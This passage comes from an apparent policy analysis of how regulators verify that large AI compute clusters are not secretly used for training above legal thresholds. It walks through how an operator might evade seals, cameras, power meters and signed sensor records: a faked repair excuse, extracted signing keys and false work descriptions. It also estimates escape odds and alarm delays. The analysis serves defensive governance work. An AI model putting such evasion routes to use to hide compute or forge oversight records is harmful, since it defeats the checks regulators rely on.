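With a 48 per cent chance of escaping detection in each interval, that operator would get about 150 days of illicit compute on average, slightly more than the 145 days it needs to perform 10²⁵ operations. Even this estimate is optimistic, because a regulator that underestimates the operator's efficiency in the first interval will probably do so again in the second, and the power meters may never expose the misuse.

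If the operator can't copy the keys and the disabled safeguard actually stops reporting, however, the missing reports would alert the regulator within a day, whichever attack the operator used. For a firmware attack, protecting the keys and making sure that the reports describe the real work are more useful than any number of seals.

### Where two layers fail together

The table multiplies the chances as if the layers failed independently, but seals and cameras both depend on the repair record. An operator could invent a reason to open all 28 racks, such as a leaking coolant connector that the manufacturer wants replaced. This excuse would explain both the broken seals and the 8,000 hours of work. If it has a 10 per cent chance of working, the operator's chance of escaping in the hands-on case rises from 0.6 to about 2.4 per cent. The regulator could require approval before any large repair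 and confirm the fault with the manufacturer.

Signing keys are a more serious common weakness. Cameras, power meters and network taps all have to sign their records with keys to show that the records are genuine. If they use the same security chip, an operator who learns to extract its key can forge the footage, the power readings and the network samples. Petrie and Aarne suggest using three processors from different manufacturers to check the accelerator, and acting on what at least two of them report, though they warn that one compromised processor could sabotage the accelerator. The same idea would work for sensors.

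Inspectors compare the records from power meters and network taps with the operator's description of the permitted work, so a convincing false description could defeat both checks. Rerunning parts of the work would help, as long as the regulator chooses the parts after the operator has committed to its records.

All the layers depend on somebody responding to an alarm. For ambiguous findings, Baker and colleagues propose escalating from a request for clarification to a focused investigation, then more intrusive checks, and finally a temporary shutdown of the cluster. These steps protect honest operators from penalties based on a faulty sensor, but they take time. If an alarm comes after one day, the operator has 14 days to explain it, and inspectors need another five to arrive, the effective interval is 20 days. In that time, 2,000 chips can perform about 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations, well below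 the EU AI Act's threshold, but 100,000 chips can perform about 7 × 10²⁵, seven times the threshold.
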